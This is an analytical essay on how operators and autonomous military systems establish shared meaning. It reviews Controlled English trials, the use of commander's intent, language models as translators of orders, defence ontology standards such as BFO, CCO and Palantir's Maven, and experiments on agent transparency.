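In *SHERLOCK*, Preece, Webberley and colleagues (2017) gave 39 students at Cardiff University a conversational app and half an hour to look for six characters around university buildings. The characters were modelled on those in the board game Cluedo, and the students reported details such as each character's location, shirt colour and fruit. They typed ordinary English, the app offered a CE version, and the information entered a shared knowledge base only if the student confirmed it.

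Of the 39 students, 29 (74 per cent) entered at least one usable fact and 27 entered more than one. The students had not practised, but they had just had a 50-minute lecture on controlled languages and a short demonstration. That success rate is decent for a game, but on a patrol it would be a problem if a quarter of the soldiers couldn't report anything.

Preece and colleagues expected more conversation to help, so they gave 20 of the students a version in which they and the app could also ask each other questions. These students did no better. They entered slightly fewer facts, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.66). The result is weak evidence about whether dialogue can settle meanings, because the app asked about missing facts, such as which sport a character played, and the students never had to define a term. CE allows users to add concepts as they go, but the experiment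 didn't include that feature, so it tells us little about the staging-area kind of conversation. The experiment also had no comparison group using a paper form or an ordinary menu.

How well do people understand the CE sentences they confirm? Zaroukian, in *Human Understanding of Controlled Natural Language in Simulated Tactical Environments*, tested this by showing people a CE rule and a diagram and asking whether the two were consistent. Her rules concerned people and books. A rule of the same form about drones would be:

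```
if (the drone D1 watches the road R1)
and (the road R2 is not the road R1)
then (the drone D1 does not watch the road R2)
```

It means no drone watches more than one road. Seventy-five people recruited online answered 74.7 per cent of such questions correctly and took almost 13 seconds on average. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Zaroukian then repeated the test with a limit of 15 seconds per question and 199 new participants. She reports an accuracy of 71.3 per cent, but only for the 132 people who scored above chance. The other 67 scored 50 per cent or less, so the average for everyone can have been at most:

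(132 × 71.3 + 67 × 50) / 199 ≈ 64 per cent

Under time pressure, people did better with "is not" than with "cannot be", a difference that hadn't appeared when they had no time limit.

The participants mostly had little knowledge of logic, and the rules were harder than simple facts like "the character 'Dr Finch' is in the location 'Gold Room'". Trained soldiers would probably do better. But the results suggest that an operator's confirmation is good evidence of agreement on a simple fact and much weaker evidence of agreement on a rule, especially if the operator is in a hurry.

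### Hawk1 and track 313

An operator and a machine can share every definition and still disagree about what to do. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) gives an air defence example in which an operator and a software agent jointly assign friendly aircraft to tasks. The agent selects one aircraft, hawk1, to fly up to track 313, a potentially hostile aircraft, and identify it visually, but the operator wants hawk1 on combat air patrol. Both define the two tasks in the same way. HATCL's "Not understood" message wouldn't help, because the software can process every word of the order.

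Wray and colleagues discuss several differences in common ground that could lie behind such a disagreement. Each calls for a different repair:

| Possible source | Repair during the mission | Repair that lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator hasn't noticed track 313. | The agent points it out. | A clearer display, if this keeps happening |
| The operator knows that friendly forces have already targeted track 313. | She tells the agent, which records the fact and its source. | Access to the same targeting data |
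| New tactics say to ignore aircraft that aren't heading towards friendly forces, but the agent has the old rule. | She overrides the assignment. | An updated rule |
| She has a rule for "fast-moving threats", and the agent has no definition of "fast-moving". | She gives a speed. | A definition in the ontology |
| She said "the threat on the left", meaning left on the screen, and the agent took it as hawk1's left. | She gives the track number. | An agreed point of reference |

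If the agent just obeys, the aircraft goes on patrol and nobody learns which row applied. That might be harmless, or the operator might have overlooked a hostile aircraft. If the agent draws its own conclusion from the order, it could also record track 313 as friendly when somebody is about to shoot it down.

This is why researchers treat common ground as a process rather than a set of shared definitions. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues describe conversation as a series of presentations and acceptances. A speaker presents something, then looks for evidence that the listener has understood it, such as a nod, a relevant next step or a paraphrase. If the evidence is missing or looks wrong, they repair the misunderstanding before going on. A paraphrase is better evidence of understanding than a word-for-word repetition, because a listener can repeat an order without understanding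 it.

Wray and colleagues propose that the agent maintain three models. "Me" contains its own assessment, "They" contains its estimate of what the operator knows, and "We" contains what the agent and operator appear to share. In the example, "Me" includes track 313 as a threat. The order for a routine patrol makes it less likely that the operator has seen the track, so "They" marks it as uncertain. The agent can find this discrepancy by comparing the two models and ask her about it.

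The weak point is that the agent builds "They" by applying its own task knowledge to the operator's estimated point of view. If that knowledge includes the outdated rule that hawk1 should identify any aircraft it can intercept, the agent will predict that an operator who had seen track 313 would have ordered an identification. She ordered a patrol, so the agent will infer that she hasn't seen the track. It will then point out an aircraft she has been watching for ten minutes and leave the real cause, the outdated rule, uncorrected. A better first question would be "Why patrol?", since her answer could distinguish between all five rows.

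The operator may not have time to answer. Wray and colleagues recognise that an agent would overwhelm her if it queried every discrepancy, so it should raise only the important ones. They also distinguish between a quick repair during the mission and a lasting one afterwards, when the operator can explain the new tactics and the team can correct the rule. Without the lasting repair, the disagreement about hawk1 will recur. Their paper is an analysis, and its ranking of the most important gaps draws on experience building military systems, other experts and documents, not on an experiment.

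### The next left

Some words have no official definition, and people settle their meaning with a particular partner. In *Ontology, AI, and Human-Machine Teaming*, an intern at the software company Galois describes such a case. The intern, who came from the Midwest, was driving when the passenger, a New Yorker, said to take "the next left". The intern started to turn at the nearest traffic light, but the passenger had meant the intersection after that. The passenger's friends from her home community agreed with her.

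"Next left" can mean the first left turn or the one after it. If those junctions lie 20 and 120 metres ahead of a ground robot, the two meanings put it on streets 100 metres apart. Both are valid left turns, so neither a grammar check nor a reasoner would flag an error.

After one such argument, a couple will usually adopt a common phrase. Psychologists call this lexical entrainment, in which people who talk to each other converge on the same words for the same things. Galois breaks it down into four operations: one person proposes an expression, and the other refines, accepts or rejects it. The result is a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement specific to those partners.

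Bingham (2026), in *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data*, tried to give a machine half of this ability. In the game he used, one player describes an abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and a partner picks it out of a set. His program turned each description into an image search, then compared the images it found with the figures. Searching for the player's exact words gave an accuracy just above 8 per cent, little better than guessing. Removing filler words and adding phrases such as "tangram figure" raised the program's accuracy from a single description to 41.66 per cent, against 20 per cent for the human players.

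This result is less impressive than it sounds. The program processed recordings of games that people had already played, so it couldn't ask questions and nobody adapted their words to it. The human players could wait or ask for more detail, so a correct first guess is a poor measure of how well they did. An image search also reflects what a phrase means to many internet users. That helps with a figure that looks like a man praying, but a pact is an agreement with one person, who may differ from the majority. If a robot interpreted "next left" as most people do, it would take the wrong street for anyone who uses the phrase differently.

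A better design would store the pact with the name of the person who made it, much as a mapping lets software interpret "wingman" according to who is speaking. This creates a risk when shifts change. If the relief operator says "next left" and the software applies her predecessor's pact, the robot takes the wrong turning even though each operator has used the phrase consistently.

Wray and colleagues see negligible benefit in personal vocabularies for tasks like air defence, where operators already use controlled language. That seems right for manoeuvres and weapons, because a standard term still works when the operator changes. Entrainment is more useful for things that no ontology could list in advance, such as "the house with the blue door" or "the crooked tree".

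### What a commander's order leaves out

A commander may define every word of an order and still leave out much of what she wants. Armies try to make up for this with a written statement of the commander's intent, which *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) reviews for the US Army Research Laboratory. Under US Army doctrine, the statement gives the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define the end state. Subordinates can then change the plan when circumstances change, as long as they still serve the purpose.

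Suppose the platoon leader orders UAV 3 to watch the bridge, and the convoy then switches to a ford two kilometres upstream. The literal order keeps the drone at the bridge. If the order also stated that the purpose was to protect the convoy, the drone's software could propose moving to the ford. An ontology can record this link with a relation such as:

servesPurpose(WatchBridge, ProtectConvoy)

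The platoon leader would still have to say whether the drone may leave the bridge without asking her.

Even people are not very good at settling meanings by talking. Holder describes a field experiment by Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders with statements of intent, and company commanders based their own orders on them. Shattuck then told both groups either that something had blocked the company's mission or that the company had finished early. The battalion commanders judged that the company commanders' responses matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and six of those 17 weren't very good matches. How long the officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some of them disagreed about the meaning of key terms, including "delay", even though they had the same doctrine.

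Orders leave out much of what guides a good subordinate. Researchers call this implicit intent, and it includes expectations, values and habits that soldiers acquire through years of shared experience. Teams that share less of it have to spell out more, so a machine needs fuller instructions than a sergeant does. But longer statements don't guarantee success. In another experiment that Holder reviews, subordinates interpreted the intent more consistently and adapted better when the statement gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost, than when it prescribed particular actions.

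Holder orders robot behaviours by how much the robot has to supply for itself. The simplest is carrying an object from one point to another. To follow "Go behind the parked car", the robot must work out which car is meant and whose point of view defines "behind". "Go there covertly" requires some account of who might see it. To "provide preliminary route clearance", it must choose its own tasks, and in still more demanding cases it may have to abandon a task for something more urgent, such as a casualty. An ontology of vehicles and places covers the first two behaviours fairly well, but the later ones depend increasingly on priorities.

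Commanders have long used the backbrief, in which a subordinate explains the plan in his or her own words, to check that the subordinate has understood it. A machine could do something similar by presenting its planned route, the limits it will observe and what it would do if the convoy moved. Holder recommends having a way to confirm and correct a robot's interpretation. This is best done during planning, when people still have time to talk.

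### Language models as translators

In 2017, Holder doubted that robots would soon use much implicit knowledge. He asked how much of this knowledge a machine could get from reading doctrine, compared with living within it. Large language models have since made that a practical question, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. The CE software failed on the sentence "I need to identify possible staging areas", but a current model would have little trouble with it.

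Ping and colleagues put a temporal logic behind the model, and *PEACE* uses a fixed tool list. Both limit what a translation can contain, which is part of what a full OWL ontology would do. The trial of *PEACE* gives no error rate to compare with those of human interpreters or the older CE software.

Even a low error rate adds up. Suppose a model translates 95 per cent of orders correctly, an invented figure, and a mission contains 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is:

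0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the platoon leader checks each translation and catches three out of four errors, the error rate per order falls to 1.25 per cent and the chance of a faultless mission rises to 0.9875²⁰ ≈ 0.78. That is a big improvement, but it depends on careful reading, which Zaroukian's participants found hard under time pressure.

An ontology can catch some errors without her. Take the order "UAV 3, stay clear of the village until the patrol has left", and four ways in which a model might get it wrong:

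| Error in the translation | What could catch it |
| --- | --- |
| It names a village that isn't in the ontology. | A check of the vocabulary |
| It includes the ban and also a task that requires flying over Aldra. | A reasoner |
| It ends the ban when the patrol arrives, not when it leaves. | The platoon leader |
| It applies the ban to UAV 2. | The platoon leader |

The last two use approved terms and contradict nothing, so they pass every automatic check. They are also easy to miss in a screen full of code, so the way the system presents the translation to her is important. If the language model paraphrases her original words, the paraphrase may be accurate even if the code names the wrong drone. The system has to generate the paraphrase from the code, preferably with fixed templates, so that an error in the code shows up in the sentence she reads.

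When CE is itself the formal version, the software uses the same sentence that the operator confirms, so no second translation can go wrong. CE's designers stressed this advantage before language models were common. Braines and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work in which OWL was the master version and CE only a readable front end. The earlier researchers couldn't show that CE was necessary, since any readable text would have done. A language model could write the CE without changes to the rest of the system.

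A good enough model may often be able to keep track of meanings without an ontology. The platoon leader would tell it once that the orchards belong to Aldra, and it would use that for the rest of the conversation. But the agreement would exist only as text among a lot of other text, so she couldn't easily query it, test it for contradictions or pass it to a drone that runs different software. She can do all three with an entry in an ontology.

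Lynn and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They argue that language models reproduce the products of human concepts, which fill people's writing, without using those concepts to perceive or act. Lynn (2026), in *Conceptual Blending in Humans and Language Models*, adds that the novel combinations in a model's output serve stand-in goals, which come from its training and the wording of the prompt. The claim about perceiving and acting is weaker now that some models take in camera images and produce drone commands. Finding out whether such a model has anything like the operator's concept of a village would require tests of its internal workings. The point about goals matters more in practice, because whoever writes the prompt that precedes the platoon leader's order can influence what her words come to mean to the model, and she may never see that prompt.

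So language models replace the weakest part of the older systems, the hand-built software that turned ordinary English into formal statements. They also make new definitions much easier to draft, because an operator can describe a staging area however she likes and correct the result. The system still needs a record of what she agreed to, at least for orders that restrict where a machine may go or what it may attack. In a backbrief, if the platoon leader asks what UAV 3 will do when the convoy moves to the ford, a language model can always produce a plausible answer, but the answer is useful only if the system first runs the drone's planner on that case and has the model describe the result.

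## Whose definitions do armed forces use?

The platoon leader can establish in UAV 3's software that the orchards belong to Aldra, but that definition covers only her and her drone. An armed force with thousands of commanders and machines needs definitions they all share. It already has many in its doctrine, the official principles and vocabulary that officers learn in training. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to put doctrine into a form that software can process.

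Doctrine leaves many definitions unsettled. In *Building An Ontology For Command & Control*, Curts and Campbell (2005), two retired US Navy officers, point out that the US Defense Department was still debating what "command and control" meant. They also describe how military systems can differ in reporting where an enemy aircraft is. One system gives height above sea level and another gives height above the ground, and either may use feet or metres. For an aircraft over an 800-metre hill, the first system might report 1,000 metres and the second 200 metres.

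### Battle Management Language and C2SIM

Battle Management Language (BML) was an attempt to write orders and reports that command systems, simulations and eventually robots could all process. A BML order states who does what, where, when and why, using fixed lists of terms. The platoon leader's order might become "UAV 3, observe, the bridge, from 05:50, to protect the convoy".

BML's developers hoped to build a single unambiguous model of command-and-control doctrine, in which a commander could express her intent without relying on context. According to *Joint Doctrine Ontology* (Morosoff, Rudnicki and colleagues, 2015), nobody had achieved this after about 15 years, although work on BML continued, especially among simulation researchers.

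The language of doctrine, like all human language, is partly ambiguous, and BML was meant to solve this problem. Officers barely notice the ambiguity because they can tell from the situation which meaning applies, but computers have trouble doing that. A fixed list of verbs doesn't remove the difficulty. If the list contains "secure", one developer can connect it to a patrol route and another to a camera that watches a road, and both systems will accept the same well-formed order.

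Morosoff and colleagues say in a single sentence that BML fell short, without explaining why or citing a test. They also had a rival approach to promote. One of them, Barry Smith, leads the work on Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), and another works for CUBRC, the company that developed the Common Core Ontologies (CCO). Still, their verdict seems right about the original ambition.

In 2020 the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved C2SIM, the successor to Battle Management Language (BML), as a standard for exchanging orders, reports and initial scenarios between command systems and simulations. C2SIM has a core ontology in OWL, and users can add terms for a particular field, such as land operations. Software generates the message format from the ontology. This makes the vocabulary easier to extend and check than BML's was, but simulations may still respond differently to the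 order "secure".

### Repairing "operational area"

The Joint Doctrine Ontology (JDO) has a smaller aim than BML. Morosoff and colleagues say they want to capture the terms of joint doctrine, not a commander's intent. Joint doctrine takes precedence over the doctrine of the separate US services, and the Defense Department's official dictionary already listed its terms. In 2015, the dictionary had 2,803 entries from 81 publications.

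Stopping here is sensible because a term like "theatre of operations" recurs in thousands of orders, so a good definition can be reused many times, whereas a commander's intent belongs to one operation and depends on what she knows and values that day. The dictionary also has an owner who can say which definition is correct.

In this method, developers first add words that the dictionary uses but doesn't define, such as "commander". They then rewrite each definition in the form "an A is a B that Cs". Finally, they translate the result into OWL so that a reasoner can look for contradictions.

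The dictionary's entry for "operational area" needed the second step. It began "An overarching term encompassing more descriptive terms", gave two examples, and ended by mentioning geographic areas in which military operations take place. Taken literally, this makes an operational area a kind of term, so a soldier could no more stand in one than in an adverb. Morosoff and colleagues replace it with "A geographic area in which military operations are conducted." In logical notation, that could be:

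OperationalArea ≡ GeographicArea ⊓ ∃siteOf.MilitaryOperation

(Read ≡ as "means the same as".)

The new definition is much better, and software can use it, but it is too broad. Suppose the platoon is searching Aldra. The search is a military operation, so Aldra is an operational area. But the search also takes place in Aldra's province, country and continent, so by this definition they are operational areas too. If the platoon leader asks the software whether UAV 3 is inside the operational area, the answer will be yes almost anywhere the drone could fly.

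Timing is also a problem. The dictionary defines a theatre of operations as an operational area that a senior commander marks out for particular operations. If a commander marks one out on Monday for an operation that starts on Thursday, a reasoner will infer on Monday that some unidentified operation is already under way there.

Officers don't make either mistake, because they know that somebody with authority draws the boundary of an operational area. The definition could say so: "a geographic area that a commander with the necessary authority has designated for military operations". But this changes what the term covers, so an ontology engineer shouldn't adopt it without asking the doctrine staff. JDO aimed to encourage this kind of exchange, in which work on the software version improves the version people read. It also aimed to trace which definitions depend on which others, so that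 a change to "base defense", for instance, would prompt a check of every entry that uses it.

Their evidence for the benefits comes from earlier projects at the US Transportation Command, where developers had cleaned up official task and capability lists in a similar way. Staff could then monitor critical information with 20 per cent fewer people and find it one to three days sooner. Morosoff and colleagues give the same figures for two projects, so it's unclear whether these are separate measurements. Either way, the figures concern searching for information. JDO was unfinished, and the paper includes no trial in which an operator used JDO's definitions to direct a machine.

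### What the 2024 memorandum requires

JDO criticizes the Pentagon's interoperability rules as too weak. It notes that one instruction required systems to work together "to the maximum extent practicable", which every system does by definition.

A firmer decision followed in January 2024, when chief data officers from the Defense Department and the intelligence community agreed to make BFO and CCO their "baseline standards", as Gambini (2024) reports in *Federal agencies adopt resource developed by UB ontologists*. BFO is the top layer and CCO the middle layer in the arrangement that OPTaC uses for its plays.

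A joint working group recommended the decision. The group had grown from five people in May 2019 to a mailing list of more than 250. Its April 2023 terms of reference task it with setting voluntary best practices and advising on clashes between overlapping ontologies. In *The DoD/IC Ontology Working Group*, Limbaugh and Rohr (2024) write that the group "does not seek to dictate compliance". In the memorandum, however, the two councils that oversee the group "direct" the use of the baselines, according to CUBRC's *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data*.

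The memorandum covers only formal ontology development, which is a narrower scope than Gambini describes when he writes that engineering projects in all the agencies will rely on BFO. A manufacturer could supply a drone's cost map and a list of labels for a camera program without using BFO, because neither is a formal ontology. An agency that builds an ontology has to start from the two baselines, but it still writes its own definition of "village".

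Semantic Arts' *A Knowledge Model for Explainable Military AI* describes work at the Defense Intelligence Agency on a model that uses the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) to combine reports about things that move, such as a truck that appears in one day's image and perhaps again in the next. The model includes a strict geographical definition of "site", so that analysts and software can tell which reports concern the same place.

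Several later developments bear on the 2024 decision, though none of them reverses it:

- Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2026 to set up a department-wide Data Ontology Governance Working Group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The group's stated aims, such as better interoperability and information sharing, don't commit it to any particular ontology.
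- In January 2026 the leaders of BFO and NIEMOpen agreed to discuss how a single data exchange could conform to both, as EIN Presswire's *Data Standards to be reconciled* (2026) reports. NIEMOpen is a standard for exchanging government data, and the Pentagon had chosen its predecessor as the basis for data exchange in 2013. So the department had two official vocabularies, and nobody had yet worked out how to use them together.
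- In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, listed poor metadata standards among the barriers to using AI. In MeriTalk's *DOD's AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers*, he says the department can require its components to follow data standards and is considering ways to do it.

Stanley's remarks suggest that the memorandum had not changed much in practice by then. An open standard does not prevent overlap either. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) sets tasks in matching terms across ten ontologies, which do not all use the same definitions. Several cover cyber security, including one managed by a standards committee, one developed with National Security Agency funding, and one maintained by an open community.

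### Robots have a separate standard

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes ontologies for robotics in its 1872 series. The original standard, from 2015, defines general terms such as "robot" and "robotic system". It builds on a top-level ontology called SUMO, whose basic categories differ from BFO's. An army that followed the Pentagon's baseline and bought a robot with an IEEE vocabulary would therefore need a mapping between the two sets of terms.

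IEEE added a standard for autonomous robots, 1872.2, in 2021. Olivares-Alarcos, Pignaton de Freitas and colleagues (2025) argue in *The need for the multiple robots ontology* that this standard provides a foundation but is insufficient for groups of robots that adapt to one another and share data through the cloud. They propose directions for a further standard, P1872.3, on multiple robots.

The search team that lost UAV 2, for example, needs more than a description of each drone's radio and sensors. It also needs terms for who holds which role, who may reassign it, and what information each drone has about the others' tasks. OPTaC supplies many of these terms for military plays. The 2025 argument appears in a four-page workshop paper, so it is better evidence that specialists see a gap than that a new ontology would improve robot teams' performance.

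### The ontology inside Maven

Soldiers are much more likely to use definitions from a commercial product than from any of these standards. The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI-enabled command-and-control platform, and its prime software integrator is the US company Palantir. Maven grew out of a 2017 project that used machine learning to analyse drone video, and now combines that video with satellite images, troop records, supply data and much else.

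Palantir calls the data model in its platform an ontology. An administrator defines object types, such as Village or Drone, and gives each type properties, such as a name and a boundary. Each property takes its values from a column in a data source. Link types connect objects, such as a drone and the unit that operates it. Action types specify which changes users may make, who may make them, and what the software checks first. For example, an action type might let an intelligence officer add a no-strike zone around Aldra's clinic.

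This fits the usual meaning of "ontology" in computing, but it works differently from OWL. An OWL reasoner could infer by itself that D7 had broken the no-fly rule, whereas a developer using Palantir's platform would normally write a query or function to find such drones. But OWL has nothing like an action type.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, an increase he linked to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, however, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gave a figure of more than 20,000 active users. The two sources may be counting different things, such as accounts and regular users.

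The combatant commands, which run US operations around the world, use Maven, as does the Joint Staff. The Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon from 1 October 2026, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a protected place in the multi-year budget. Eight days before that deadline, Harper still described the change as ordered, not completed.

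Maven is mostly used to help people make decisions, not to command robots. It fuses data, marks possible targets on a screen and suggests which weapon to assign to each. If an officer extends Aldra's boundary in Maven to include the orchards, the map on her colleagues' screens will change, but UAV 3's route won't unless an engineer has connected that boundary to the drone's flight software.

The definitions still have serious effects, because people act on what the screen shows. According to Tom's Hardware, the head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The same article reports that an Army corps had used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would get 50, or one every 72 seconds. That is enough time to look at an image,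 but hardly enough to ask what the software counts as a military vehicle.

### Who may redefine a village?

Suppose an army decides that "village" should include any orchard or field the villagers work in every day. In US joint doctrine, the change would go through the Joint Staff's terminology programme and wait for a revision of the relevant publication. In an ontology built on CCO, whoever maintains the definition of "village" could change it. CCO itself is open source, so anyone can copy it and add to it, but a governance board decides what goes into the official version. BFO has only about 30 classes and would hardly ever need to change for something like this.

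In Palantir's platform, an administrator with the right permissions could edit the object type within hours, and everyone who uses that type would get the new version. This speed is an advantage in a war. It also means that a definition can change for thousands of people who had no say in it, so it matters a great deal who holds those permissions.

"Company-owned ontology" is therefore slightly misleading. The customer can write the definitions, and the Marine Corps message that Vincent quotes describes Maven as "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial software with department-owned data and interfaces. The company controls the software that puts the definitions into effect. If the Pentagon moved to a rival platform, it could take its records of villages and drones with it, but it would probably need to rebuild the links, permissions, actions and functions, which determine much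 of what "village" means in daily use.

Advocates of open standards have long warned about this. Curts and Campbell wanted an ontology independent of any country, service or contractor, "appropriate to all and specific to none". John Beverley, who co-directs the ontology research centre at Buffalo with Smith, told Gambini that earlier contractors' solutions hadn't scaled because what worked for one vendor didn't necessarily work for another.

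Smith's own example is the Airbus A380. In 2006, engineers working on different parts of the fuselage had design software that represented holes in conflicting ways, and the wiring came out too short. By his account, this cost $6 billion to fix. The teams were using different versions of one company's program, so having a single supplier, as a defender of Palantir might recommend, doesn't guarantee a single set of definitions. A top-level ontology would have helped only if both teams had connected their design software to it.

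The Pentagon's case for Maven is mainly practical. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's statement that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. When each system is retired, its vocabulary goes out of use too. Mazol says everybody wants Maven once they see what it can do. The growth in users supports him up to a point, though many of them joined during a war, on a platform their superiors were promoting. We also can't tell from this growth whether users understand the platform's terms in the same way.

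Allies face a harder choice. They can download CCO for free and read every definition, but some have already chosen another open framework. Parts of the Australian defence sector, for example, use IES4 and would need a mapping to BFO. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, so its staff can work with the same kinds of objects and links as the Americans. The shared format makes the two versions easier to connect, but they don't automatically share definitions. Aldra could still end at the last house in NATO's version and include the orchards in the American one.

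An army could keep its definitions in an open ontology, load them into Palantir's platform as object types, and load the same definitions into any later platform. Somebody would have to keep the two copies in sync, and an administrator in a hurry might edit only the one that soldiers see. The open copy would also preserve only what OWL can express, so the contract should give the army the right to export its actions and permissions as well, in a form that a competitor's engineers can read.

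## Does a shared ontology improve understanding, trust or performance?

An army has to pay people to write, agree on and update the definitions in an ontology, so it needs to know what it gets for the money. Advocates of ontologies promise several benefits, often together, and each one needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines from different makers can work together. | One machine sends an order and the other carries it out correctly. | Both machines accept the message. |
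| The operator understands what the machine is doing. | She predicts its next moves better than she does without the ontology. | She says the screen is clear. |
| The team performs better. | Teams with the ontology complete more missions correctly than teams without it. | A team with the ontology completes a mission. |

None of these claims follows from another. For example, two drones can exchange a village boundary without error even if both copies leave out the orchards. The platoon leader can also understand exactly why UAV 3 is about to cross Aldra but have no time to stop it.

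The table omits trust because more trust isn't always better. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, uses a definition in which appropriate trust keeps both misuse and disuse low. Misuse is relying on a machine when it is wrong, and disuse is ignoring it when it is right. An ontology that made operators trust every drone more would probably reduce disuse but increase misuse.

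### Two small trials

*Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence. It describes an ontology meant to let people and machines record habits that develop while they work together. In the study's rescue task, a person and a robot clear rocks off an earthquake victim. One habit is that the person removes the small rocks, then waits while the robot removes the large ones. The ontology has terms for the actors, objects and tasks, the order of the tasks, and the conditions under which the habit applies. A person describes a habit by dragging blocks into two boxes on a screen, one for the situation and one for "what we do".

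Ten students near the end of AI-related master's programmes practised the task, watched 14 short video clips of people doing it with the robot, and described the habits they saw. Overall, their descriptions made sense and at least partly matched the researchers' own. But they left out anything that required the person to wait for the robot, although they often recorded the robot waiting for the person. Most also sometimes described the two partners' actions separately, without connecting them. They had trouble describing how the person directed the robot, for instance by standing still or moving back and forth.

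The students described the robot as waiting, so they didn't leave out the person's waits for lack of a word. They may not have thought of a person standing still as doing anything. A robot that learned the habit from such a description wouldn't learn that its partner is supposed to stay back while it moves the large rocks.

In the study, people who knew a lot about AI were able to use this vocabulary to describe a recording. No group did the same task in plain English or with different terms, and no robot acted on the descriptions. The study therefore provides a little evidence about understanding and none about performance.

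Firefighters tried a different ontology in a more realistic setting. *Ontology Design for Task Allocation and Management in Urban Search and Rescue* (Saad, Hindriks and Neerincx, 2018) describes a part of the TRADR rescue-robot project that uses firefighters' own vocabulary. When a team leader needs a photograph, for example, the software looks for someone whose ground robot has a high-resolution camera and enough battery. Three teams used the system over two days at a training site in Rozenburg, the Netherlands. After an introduction of about 20 minutes, they searched the scene of a mock industrial explosion and inspected a suspicious barrel.

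All three team leaders said that the terms were clear and the help with assigning tasks was intuitive. But the operators didn't update the status of their tasks, explaining that in a real mission they report back only when they finish or run into a problem. So a task could still be marked "pending" on the leader's screen when the robot was already at the barrel. Everyone understood the word, but the entry was out of date because the software relied on interim updates that firefighters don't normally give.

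Saad and colleagues interviewed the team leaders informally after each run and found that they liked the system. The researchers did not make the natural comparison with the paper notes leaders normally take, so they cannot say whether the leaders made better decisions with the system.

Both trials were civilian. None of the military work described so far, including the *Onto4MAT* scenario and the tests of Controlled English, includes a controlled trial that isolates an ontology's effect on a team. The evaluation of IMPACT, the base-defence system with plays, covered a whole interface, so it did not isolate this effect.

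### Three levels of transparency

Researchers have done much more work on what a machine should show its operator, whatever vocabulary it uses. Many use the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which US Army researchers published in 2014. It adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out the corresponding levels of information for a machine. The examples here are invented.

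| Level | What the machine displays | Example for UAV 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | "Flying to the bridge by the northern route" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account | "The direct route crosses Aldra" |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, including the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Arriving at 06:02, give or take two minutes" |

In Endsley's account, each stage builds on the one before, but a display can show SAT levels in any combination. For example, it could give the arrival time without the reason for the detour.

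The SAT model specifies what kinds of information to give operators, but not which words to use. A display could satisfy all three levels even if "Aldra" means one area on the drone's map and a different one to the platoon leader. An ontology might supply better words, but experiments with SAT mostly test whether giving operators more information helps.

### Plan A or plan B

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known of these experiments. College students commanded air, ground and sea vehicles in a simplified version of IMPACT. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Each student did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

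The agent recommended plan A, but in three of every eight missions plan B was better because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. A student who always accepted plan A would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. When the agent was more transparent, students more often accepted its good recommendations and rejected its bad ones, and they trusted it more. Their workload and response times didn't increase, although earlier research had found that extra information slowed people down and tired them.

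It may have worked because a display that lists what the agent considered lets an operator see that news she has just heard from her commander is missing. An ontology could help, because she can only recognise an omission if she understands the items on the list.

A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other predictions. The students again did best with the most information, and their workload again did not change, but they took longer to decide. The published accounts differ on trust. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports more trust in the agent's ability to analyse information at the higher levels, while Barnes and colleagues report no significant improvement on trust scales when the display included uncertainty.

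The 2018 article also describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carries an infantry squad's supplies. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot through a small display of icons. They understood its reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display had all three levels than when it had only the first two. These effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in scores (η² ≈ 0.06). Also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit.

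By the early 2020s, the evidence was positive overall but uneven. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. Only two found that transparency increased workload. Nine measured situation awareness, with results split between improvement and no effect. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the experiments used participants who weren't experts in the simulated job.

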